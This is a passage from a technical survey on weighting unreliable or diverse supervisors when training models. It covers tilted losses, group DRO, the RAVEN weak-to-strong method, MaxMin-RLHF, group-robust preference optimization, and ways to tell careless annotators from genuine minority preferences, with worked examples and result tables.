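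Some arithmetic suggests why the tilt worked so well. A guess is right one time in ten, so 28% of all labels are correct and each wrong class gets 8%. A student that learns these frequencies from the pooled labels has a loss of 1.27 on a reliable annotator's labels and 2.40 on a guesser's. At $t = -2$, each reliable annotator gets about 9.5 times a guesser's weight, which raises the 20 reliable annotators' combined share from 20% to 70%. Training with these weights makes the student more confident, which raises its loss on the guessers' labels and lowers their weight further. If the student can fit the correct labels fully, the guessers' weight shrinks toward zero.

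Group DRO would instead give more weight to the supervisors the student fits worst, and its student would give every class the same probability, as with the random clicker earlier.

Knowing who labeled what helps a lot here, because hundreds of random labels from one person form an obvious pattern, while a single wrong label can look like a hard example. Li and colleagues also applied the tilt to single examples, without using annotator identities, on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise. Accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 28.4% for pooled training and 82.5% for the tilt with annotator identities. The tests with and without identities used different networks, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

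The test is easy because every annotator is either perfect or useless and no two share a mistake. Li and colleagues also tried five annotators. Four replaced 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of their labels with random ones, and the fifth, an adversary, always gave a wrong label. The tilt beat removing the worst one or two annotators by hand and came close to training on all the clean labels. This is plausible even with the adversary, because the other annotators outnumbered the adversary and the student's loss on the adversary's labels would have stayed high.

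The method failed in simulations where 40% or 80% of the data points were corrupted in a structured way. The model with a negative tilt fitted the corrupted points and had a high error on the clean ones. Errors that follow a consistent pattern tend to have a low loss, so a negative tilt gives them more weight.

A designer can also combine positive and negative tilts. Li and colleagues took a yes-or-no dataset in which one answer was 20 times rarer than the other and simulated ten annotators, three of whom guessed. They used $t = -2$ across annotators and $t = 50$ across the two answers within each annotator's labels. Accuracy on the rare answer was 80.6%, compared with 24.0% for pooled training, and overall accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.1%. This combination is sensible because it gives more weight to the answer the model fits worst and less weight to the annotators it fits worst.

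Later work gives the method more support but doesn't settle the question about supervisors. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, prove that their training algorithms converge and find that training takes at most two to three times as long as pooled training. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, study negative tilts on single examples. If the average squared loss is at most $\kappa^2$, a tilt of $t$ understates the ordinary expected loss by at most $|t|\kappa^2$. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the tilt shrinks at the same rate. With 10,000 clean examples, that tilt is of the order of −0.01, far weaker than the −2 that worked against 80 guessing annotators. A strong discount therefore suits cases where bad labels are suspected, and has a drawback when the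 labels are good.

### Learning the weights together with the student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to weak-to-strong training. It addresses weak models that label data unlike their training data. In one test, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. Weak models that look equally good on familiar data can also differ widely on unfamiliar data, so the choice among them matters more.

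Their method, called RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted mixture of the weak models' predictions and learns the weights at the same time. On images, where the mixture combines predicted probabilities, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{q} \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, L_k(\theta),$$

where $L_k$ is the student's average cross-entropy loss on weak model $k$'s predictions. This is the weighted form of group DRO with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum, and it corresponds to a tilt of minus infinity. Training approaches that extreme gradually:

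1. Find the examples on which all the weak models give the same answer, and train the student on those alone with equal weights. This warm-up takes 10%, 20% or 50% of the training run.
2. Move on to all the examples. For each batch, mix the weak models' predictions with the current weights and take one training step on the student.
3. In the same step, subtract from each model's weight an amount proportional to the student's loss on that model's predictions.
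4. Raise any weight that has fallen below a tiny positive number to that number, then divide all the weights by their sum.

Steps 3 and 4 together let a model gain weight only if its share of the weight exceeds its share of the total loss. When the weights are equal, the models with below-average loss gain weight. Early differences then grow. A model whose weight has dropped to 10% can regain weight only if its loss falls below 10% of the total, which is very unlikely when all the losses are of similar size.

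The table gives test accuracy in percent. The weak models in each test differ only in their random starting point and training settings. For the image datasets, each student is a large pretrained vision model, and only a final linear layer is trained.

| Dataset | Weak model | Student, one weak model | Student, three with equal weights | Student, three with RAVEN | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
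| Wildlife photos | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tumor images | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Land use | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Product reviews, Llama models | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Product reviews, Qwen models | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

Jeon and colleagues report a 55% improvement on the image tasks, which is the relative increase in the average share of the performance gap recovered. That share rose from 10.4% with equal weights to 16.1% with RAVEN, so most of the gap to a student with correct labels remained. The image gains of 1.5 to 3.4 points are also smaller than the standard deviation of RAVEN's accuracy between runs, although the averages cover ten runs. The results on reviews are stronger, with gains over equal weights of at least 2.5 points and variation between runs of only about 0.1. RAVEN recovered 75% and 86% of the gap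 there.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. On ImageNet photographs, where the weak models labeled familiar data, RAVEN scored 67.9% and equal weights 67.1%. On medical exam questions, with a 7-billion-parameter student, RAVEN scored 26.5% and equal weights 25.7%, but training on correct labels gave only 27.6%. Jeon and colleagues also had weak models judge which of two chatbot replies was better. With weak models trained on helpfulness and a student trained for harmlessness, a GPT-4o judge preferred the RAVEN student's replies 64.0% of the time, against 62.7% for equal weights and 67.0% for correct labels.

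### Whether the highest weight goes to the best supervisor

Jeon and colleagues write that the student usually gave the highest weight to the weak model that was most accurate on the target data, although the student never received ground-truth labels. Their evidence is weight curves and a description of how often the most accurate model got the highest weight. They also found a strong correlation between a weak model's accuracy and the accuracy of a student trained on it, so the choice of weak model matters, but this correlation doesn't involve the weights.

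Most of the benefit seems to come from this selection. A student trained only on the best weak model, which nobody could identify without correct labels, averaged 51.7% on the three image datasets, compared with 52.0% for RAVEN. However, RAVEN tended to pick the wrong model when the weak models' accuracies differed most, which is when a wrong choice does the most harm. On wildlife photos, the standard deviation of those accuracies was 9.8 points when it picked wrongly and 7.1 when it picked correctly. On tumor images, the figures were 6.9 and 3.4. It never picked the wrong model on land use.

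The weights and the student both change to lower the same loss, so training can lower it without the student learning anything, by putting excessive weight on the weak model most similar to the student's initial classifier. The warm-up is meant to prevent this. Without it, average accuracy on the image datasets was 51.4% instead of 52.0%, and accuracy on land use was slightly better. The shortcut did little damage in these tests, but the weak models had the same architecture and the same training data. A pool that contained an earlier version of the student would be a much harsher test, since that version's mistakes would match the student's and count as agreement.

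Jeon and colleagues explain the method's success by assuming that the combined prediction of all the weak models is usually close to that of the best one. If so, a student that first learns the combined prediction will have the lowest loss on the best model. The assumption fails when only the pharmacist answers the tricky questions correctly. The pharmacist then has the highest loss, so a rule that favors low losses reduces their weight. The warm-up can't help, because it leaves out every question on which the pharmacist disagrees with the others.

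A single weight per supervisor also handles specialists poorly, because it can't give the pharmacist more weight only on drug questions. Jeon and colleagues tried a separate weight for each weak model on each example, but average accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 52.0% for one weight per model. They attribute the lower accuracy to harder optimization. When they trained each weak model on data from a different camera location, hospital or period, which resembles a group of specialists, RAVEN averaged 51.2%, compared with 49.4% for equal weights.

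For each example, Liu and Alahi's method chooses the supervisor closest to the student's current prediction. They treat the latest student as the best available approximation of the correct answers, because training a separate model to route examples to supervisors would need correct labels. Jeon and colleagues adapted this method to their setting, and RAVEN beat it by three to six points on the image datasets with the same number of weak models. Both methods depend on the student being right more often than not about which supervisor to trust.

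Jeon and colleagues did not use group DRO as a baseline, so their results don't show how much worse it would have done. The student's loss tended to be lowest on the most accurate weak models, so group DRO would probably have given more weight to the least accurate ones. The nearest comparison is equal weights, which did worse than RAVEN in every row of the table.

### A supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student

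Knowing every supervisor's accuracy is not enough to decide how to weight the supervisors. In the simplest case Li and Cai study, the student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent.

Suppose that one supervisor has an average squared error of 1.01, of which the student can represent only 0.01, and another has an error of 0.25, all of which the student can represent. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate mixture of the two gives the first supervisor 20% of the weight, while the best mixture for the student gives it 96%. The student inherits a squared error of 0.161 from the first mixture and 0.010 from the second. Li and Cai prove that the ratio of the first error to the second can be arbitrarily large.

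Their other main result is that the supervisors' labels don't always determine the best weights. In their example, three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1, describe every input, and the student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. One supervisor always answers $2u + z + v$ and the other $-2u + z - v$. The correct answer is either always $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or always its negative. Nothing in the inputs, the labels or the trained students distinguishes these two cases, but the best weights for the supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in the first case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the second.

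This result applies to every rule in this section, because group DRO, a tilted loss and RAVEN all compute their weights from the student's losses on the supervisors' labels, and those losses are the same in both cases. Equal weights, which group DRO also chooses here, add 0.25 to the student's lowest achievable squared error in either case. Li and Cai show that no rule can guarantee less without correct labels. Weights of 5/8 and 3/8 add nothing if they are assigned correctly and 1 if they are reversed. A rule that follows the lowest loss may copy a single supervisor, which adds 2.25 or 6.25 depending on the case.

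In a simulated pool of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. All the experiments are synthetic, and the theory covers a shared linear student, not a fine-tuned network. The numbers are therefore illustrative, but the impossibility result already holds in this simple setting.

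### Weighting by noise, and then swapping the noise

Inverse-variance weighting gives less weight to noisy supervisors without using the student's loss. Each supervisor's weight is proportional to $1/\sigma_k^2$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of its random error. If the supervisors are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, these weights give the most accurate weighted average. A designer can estimate the variances from repeated ratings of the same item or from each supervisor's loss floor.

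In the rating example, worker A's variance is 0.09 and worker B's is 0.01, so A gets 10% of the weight and B gets 90%. The student ends at $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, close to the correct value of 0, whereas under group DRO it ends at 0.30.

If A and B swap variances, A is still 0.4 too high but is now consistent, and B is right on average but noisy. The weights swap too, so the student ends at $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, while group DRO ends at 0.10.

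| Rule | Biased worker is noisier | Biased worker is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Group DRO | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Training on excess risk ignores the noise, so it also ends at 0.20 in both cases. Estimating the variances from the student's own losses makes the weights more extreme, because as the student moves toward one worker, it fits the other worse, and that worker then gets even less weight. Repeating this until the weights settle gives 0.017 in the first column and 0.383 in the second.

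The same reversal occurs in the earlier yes-or-no example, where either the careless or the careful supervisor habitually gets the longest questions wrong. If the careless supervisor does, a student trained with $t = -2$ gives the correct answer to these questions a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.24 under group DRO. If the careful supervisor does, the probabilities are 0.28 with $t = -2$ and 0.76 under group DRO.

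The better rule depends on whether noisier supervisors are also more biased, which the labels alone do not reveal. A designer can still ask how sure they would have to be. Suppose that exactly one of the two workers is biased by 0.4, and let $p$ be the probability that it is the noisier one. The expected squared errors are

$$\underbrace{0.1296 - 0.128\,p}_{\text{inverse variance}}, \qquad \underbrace{0.04}_{\text{equal weights}}, \qquad \underbrace{0.01 + 0.08\,p}_{\text{group DRO}}.$$

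Inverse-variance weighting is best when $p$ is above 0.70, and group DRO is best when it is below 0.375. In between, equal weights are best.

For crowd workers paid by the item, a probability above 0.70 seems reasonable, because someone who rushes probably makes both kinds of mistake. It seems less reasonable when the pool includes automated supervisors, because a hand-written rule would get all the weight even if it were wrong, and an expert who changes their mind about borderline cases would get almost none.

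Gold labels can settle the question. In the rating example, if a worker's ratings have a variance of 0.09, about five gold ratings give the same 5% test as before an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.4. This assumes that the worker is equally biased on every comment. If the bias affects only some comments, the gold set has to include those.

Li and Cai show that with $m$ supervisors and $n$ gold labels, a designer can choose weights whose expected excess error is at most $v^2(m-1)/n$, where $v^2$ bounds the average squared size of the gold answers for any input. Keeping this bound fixed requires more gold labels as the number of supervisors grows, but not as the student gets larger.

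## When supervisors differ in preferences rather than reliability

Gold labels can settle a disagreement only when the question has a correct answer. When people choose between two chatbot replies, a beginner who wants every step explained and a night-shift nurse who wants two lines can both be right. If the student model has high loss on the nurse's choices, it serves the nurse badly, and giving those choices more weight is a fair remedy. Training for the worst-served supervisor is then a deliberate choice about fairness.

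Developers usually train on such choices with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$ and predicts that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}}.$$

They then fine-tune the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

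### One reward model for opposed preferences

Suppose 80% of people always choose the detailed reply and 20% always choose the short one. The reward model receives the replies but not who is choosing, so its best prediction is 80% for the detailed reply, however many labels it trains on. Fine-tuning then exaggerates the majority's lead. The best fine-tuned model multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model found both replies equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to 1.

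Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version for reward models that are linear in features of the reply. The distance between the shared reward parameters and those that fit group $u$ is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population, $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's choices differ from everyone else's. With two groups of 80% and 20%, this bound is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. A second bound covers the reward that the group loses after fine-tuning. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It rules out a single reward model that represents every group faithfully, but a chatbot that receives information about the user could still serve them all.

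They also tested the claim with GPT-4 playing annotators with two opposed sets of preferences. When the two groups were equally large, one reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 71.6% of the larger group's choices and 42.0% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

Their remedy has two stages. The first finds the groups from the choices alone:

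1. Start with several reward models, one for each expected group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.

The second stage fine-tunes the language model. Each step finds the group whose reward model gives the current replies the lowest average score, then trains the language model on that group's scores. Chakraborty and colleagues base this on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which, like Rawls's criterion, puts the worst-off first.

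GPT-4 also judged the results. For three pairs of groups, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each fine-tuned model beat the 7-billion-parameter model it started from. In the last row, group B is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1, A | Pair 1, B | Pair 2, A | Pair 2, B | Pair 3, A | Pair 3, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
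| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

The method beats the ten-to-one model by 10 to 15 points for group B. But it seems to have trained on evenly split groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and there its lead for group B is 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so a win rate could move by about seven points by chance. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the group with the lowest reward is also a minority, which is the case MaxMin-RLHF was designed for. The paper's own method learns what the groups' choices have in common, and the paper reports win rates up to 20% higher.

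The annotators simulated by GPT-4 followed their instructions, so the experiment contained no careless group. In step 2, random clickers would probably be assigned to the least confident reward model, because their average loss is 0.69 under a model that gives each reply a probability of 0.5 and 1.20 under one that gives one reply 0.9. If the least confident model belonged to a small minority, the clickers would make it capture that minority's preferences less accurately.

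If a group contained only random clickers, its reward model would give every reply the same score. Whenever that group had the lowest score, the update would contain only the penalty, which would pull the language model back toward its starting point. Comparing the groups' scores also requires a common scale, because adding 5 to every score in one reward model leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off.

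### Worst-group training on the choices themselves

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, skip the reward model. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the language model on the pairs of replies themselves. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. For a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

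$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta h}\right), \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The worst-group version uses this loss in the group DRO objective, with groups of people.

The group weights grow exponentially with accumulated loss, as in ordinary group DRO. The main difference is that the algorithm draws groups in proportion to their size, then multiplies both the loss in the weight update and the gradient by $N/N_g$, the total number of examples divided by the number in the group. A group with 2% of the data is drawn in about one step out of fifty, and its factor is 50. For convex losses, the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at the same rate as in group DRO. Before training, $h$ is zero and every group's loss is 0.69,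 so no group gains weight relative to the others at first.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective can be too conservative and can lower average performance. They therefore propose a trade-off parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_\pi \; (1 - \chi) \sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi) + \chi \max_g L_g(\pi).$$

The fixed weights $\mu_g$ can be equal for all groups. At $\chi = 0$ the model minimizes a weighted average of the group losses, and at $\chi = 1$ it minimizes only the worst group's loss. For values in between, each group keeps at least $(1 - \chi)\mu_g$ of the weight. The paper leaves the choice of $\chi$ to future work. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min training as the $p = -\infty$ end of a family of aggregation rules, much as group DRO is the limit of tilted training as the positive tilt grows.

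The first experiments used 300 simulated comparisons from two groups, split either 50/50 or 20/80. In the main tests, the worst-group method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. When the groups differed only in size, it did just slightly better than a simpler method that weights each example by the inverse of its group's size. In a variant with different features, a squared-loss version of the method overfitted, and it chose worse actions than ordinary training despite having a lower worst-group loss.

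The other experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country, and a 2-billion-parameter language model. Each example paired a country's most popular answer with a randomly chosen one. With squared loss, worst-group training lowered the highest loss among the five countries and raised the lowest accuracy, averaged over five runs. It put more weight on the two groups that had the lowest accuracy before this stage of training. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most examples, so a shortage of data can't explain its low accuracy.

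Every prompt named the country, so the model could give each country a different answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that in that case, if the model can take any form, the best policy for the worst group is the same as the best policy for ordinary training. Their gains therefore come from limited data and training, or from a model that can't fit every group at once, rather than from a compromise between opposed preferences. When groups' preferences really conflict, naming the group is often the better solution, but the chatbot then needs to know who is asking. Naming the country also wouldn't help people whose tastes are unusual for their country, because the labels contain only the most popular answer.

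Neither experiment had careless labelers. In the simulation, labelers always preferred the reply with the higher true reward, and the survey data used answers that already summarized the views of many people.

### How a careless group takes the minority's place

Real preference labels are much noisier. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that find errors in 20% to 40% of the annotations in commonly used datasets.

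Suppose three groups of supervisors, a majority, a minority and a careless group, compare pairs of replies. In 80% of the pairs, one reply is clearly better. In the other 20%, the replies differ only in style, one formal and one plain. The majority picks the better reply 90% of the time in the first kind of pair and the formal reply 90% of the time in the second. The minority is equally good at picking the better reply, but when the replies differ only in style, it picks the plain one 90% of the time. The careless group has the majority's tastes but rushes, so it makes the majority's usual choice only 75% of the time on both kinds of pair.

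Neither of the two candidate models has information about who is asking. Both assign probability 0.9 to the better reply. When the replies differ in style, the majority-leaning model assigns 0.8 to the formal one and the compromise model assigns 0.5. The last two columns give the excess risk.

| Group | Loss floor | Loss, majority-leaning | Loss, compromise | Excess, majority-leaning | Excess, compromise |
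|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.325 | 0.332 | 0.399 | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| Minority | 0.325 | 0.554 | 0.399 | 0.229 | 0.074 |
| Careless | 0.562 | 0.638 | 0.662 | 0.075 | 0.100 |

Without the careless group, group DRO would choose the compromise, because its worst group loss is 0.399, compared with 0.554 for the majority-leaning model. When the careless group is included, it has the highest loss under both models, so group DRO considers only that group's loss. That loss is 0.638 under the majority-leaning model and 0.662 under the compromise, so group DRO picks the majority-leaning model, which probably leaves the minority where pooled training would have. Excess-risk training picks the compromise, whose worst excess risk is 0.100, compared with 0.229 for the majority-leaning model.

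Group DRO's choice of model depends on the careless group's taste in style. If that group shared the minority's taste, its loss would be 0.776 under the majority-leaning model and 0.662 under the compromise, and group DRO would choose the compromise.

With equal fixed weights, the compromise has the lower average loss, so any value of the trade-off parameter $\chi$ below about 0.47 selects it, and any higher value selects the majority-leaning model. Raising $\chi$ above that threshold to protect the minority would therefore hurt it.

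Some newer methods protect against both noisy labels and the worst case over groups. *TPO* (2026) allows for errors in the preference labels, changes in the prompts, and changes in the group weights together. Its protection against label errors keeps the model from becoming ever more confident, which limits the loss on a careless click. But a careless group's choices would still be the hardest to predict, so the group weighting could probably favor that group. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains for the worst preference probabilities close to the recorded ones, and argues that more data is unlikely to remove the uncertainty in human preferences. It does this for each pair of replies rather than for groups of people, so no group gains weight for being careless, but a neglected minority gets no special protection either.

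### Telling a careless group from a minority

Agreement with the majority doesn't distinguish the two groups in the example. The minority makes the majority's usual choice on $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of pairs, and the careless group does so on 75%. A method that estimates reliability from agreement would therefore rate them about equally reliable.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) jointly estimates correct labels and each annotator's reliability, then scales training updates by that reliability. This should reduce the effect of careless labeling, but it could also treat a consistent minority as unreliable. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) deliberately favors the general public's preferences. It notes that minority labels in image comparisons can come from mistakes or from subjective judgment, and it reduces the influence of both. That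 is defensible for a product meant to please most people, but it is the opposite of training for the worst-served group.

Asking people the same question twice works better. If each answer is an independent draw, a member of the majority or the minority makes the same choice both times $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, and a careless person does so $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. About 80 repeated pairs from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The designer could then fix the careless group's labels or leave them out, and run worst-group training on the rest.

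Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend tests of this kind in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. They advise excluding or down-weighting answers with no preference behind them, and keeping weak preferences but interpreting them cautiously.

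In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent annotators can therefore shift the aggregate label as well as add noise to it, and a model trained with a worst-group method that gave them more weight could learn that shift.

Repeating questions can't detect every problem. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators rating how "helpful" a reply is, where one may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would answer consistently while rating a different quality. Giving the second annotator extra weight would then fit the model to an ambiguity in the questionnaire rather than to a neglected preference.

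All of these checks require knowing who gave each label, and public datasets often leave that out. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for releasing individual labels and notes that the popular dataset HelpSteer2 at first provided only the average score of five annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* had to use each annotation's position in the HelpSteer2 data as a stand-in for the annotator's identity.

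Even with annotators' identities, a statistical model has to estimate both what each person wants and how carefully they choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that give each annotator a number for how closely their choices follow the underlying reward. According to the review, it is an open question when sparse and conflicting comparisons contain enough information to estimate such quantities.

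Another option is to collect better labels from the people whose labels are poor. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies AI simulators that predict individual people's choices, and finds that they are less accurate for some people than for others. Its method decides whose real choices to collect next, using a social welfare objective that measures label quality. The method predicted preferences better both for people in the training data and for new people. In the three-group example, this would mean paying the careless group to answer more slowly instead of giving its existing labels more weight.

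### Consistent judgments that are factually wrong

Suppose that in the 20% of pairs where the minority differs from the others, one reply says antibiotics don't cure colds, the other says they do, and the minority consistently prefers the false reply. If the percentages stay the same, so do all the numbers in the table. Excess-risk training still picks the compromise, which now gives the false reply a probability of 0.5.

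One argument for counting the minority's choices is that the majority or the company usually decides which judgments are mistakes, and the majority may be wrong. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes earlier work on hate speech, where the majority vote may be systematically wrong if the targeted group is a minority of the annotators. Members of that group may recognize an insult that others miss. People also have a legitimate interest in a chatbot that takes their outlook seriously, and a model that ignores a whole group's views may lose that group's trust.

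One objection is that many choices combine a wish with a belief. The people who prefer the antibiotics reply want to get well, and they think antibiotics will help. If they learned otherwise, most of them would probably choose the other reply. A model that learns their choice matches their label without helping them get well. Other people can also be harmed, since the same model answers everyone, and worst-group training can give the mistaken group more influence than its size would.

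The case against counting such judgments is stronger when they concern factual claims that can be checked. The egalitarian rule is based on how well off each group is, and a false answer about medicine leaves people worse off even if they like it. This argument doesn't apply to judgments about whether a joke is offensive or a warning is patronizing, because a group's reaction is then part of what the model should learn.

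A designer can often separate preferences from errors by asking about them separately. Annotators could first judge whether each reply is accurate, which gold labels can check, and then choose between accurate replies by preference. Worst-group training would apply only to these choices. When a single choice has to cover both, the designer can test whether people keep it after learning the relevant facts. If they change it, the first choice was a mistake, and if they don't, it is better to treat it as a preference. The test is expensive, and it depends on someone deciding which facts to present.
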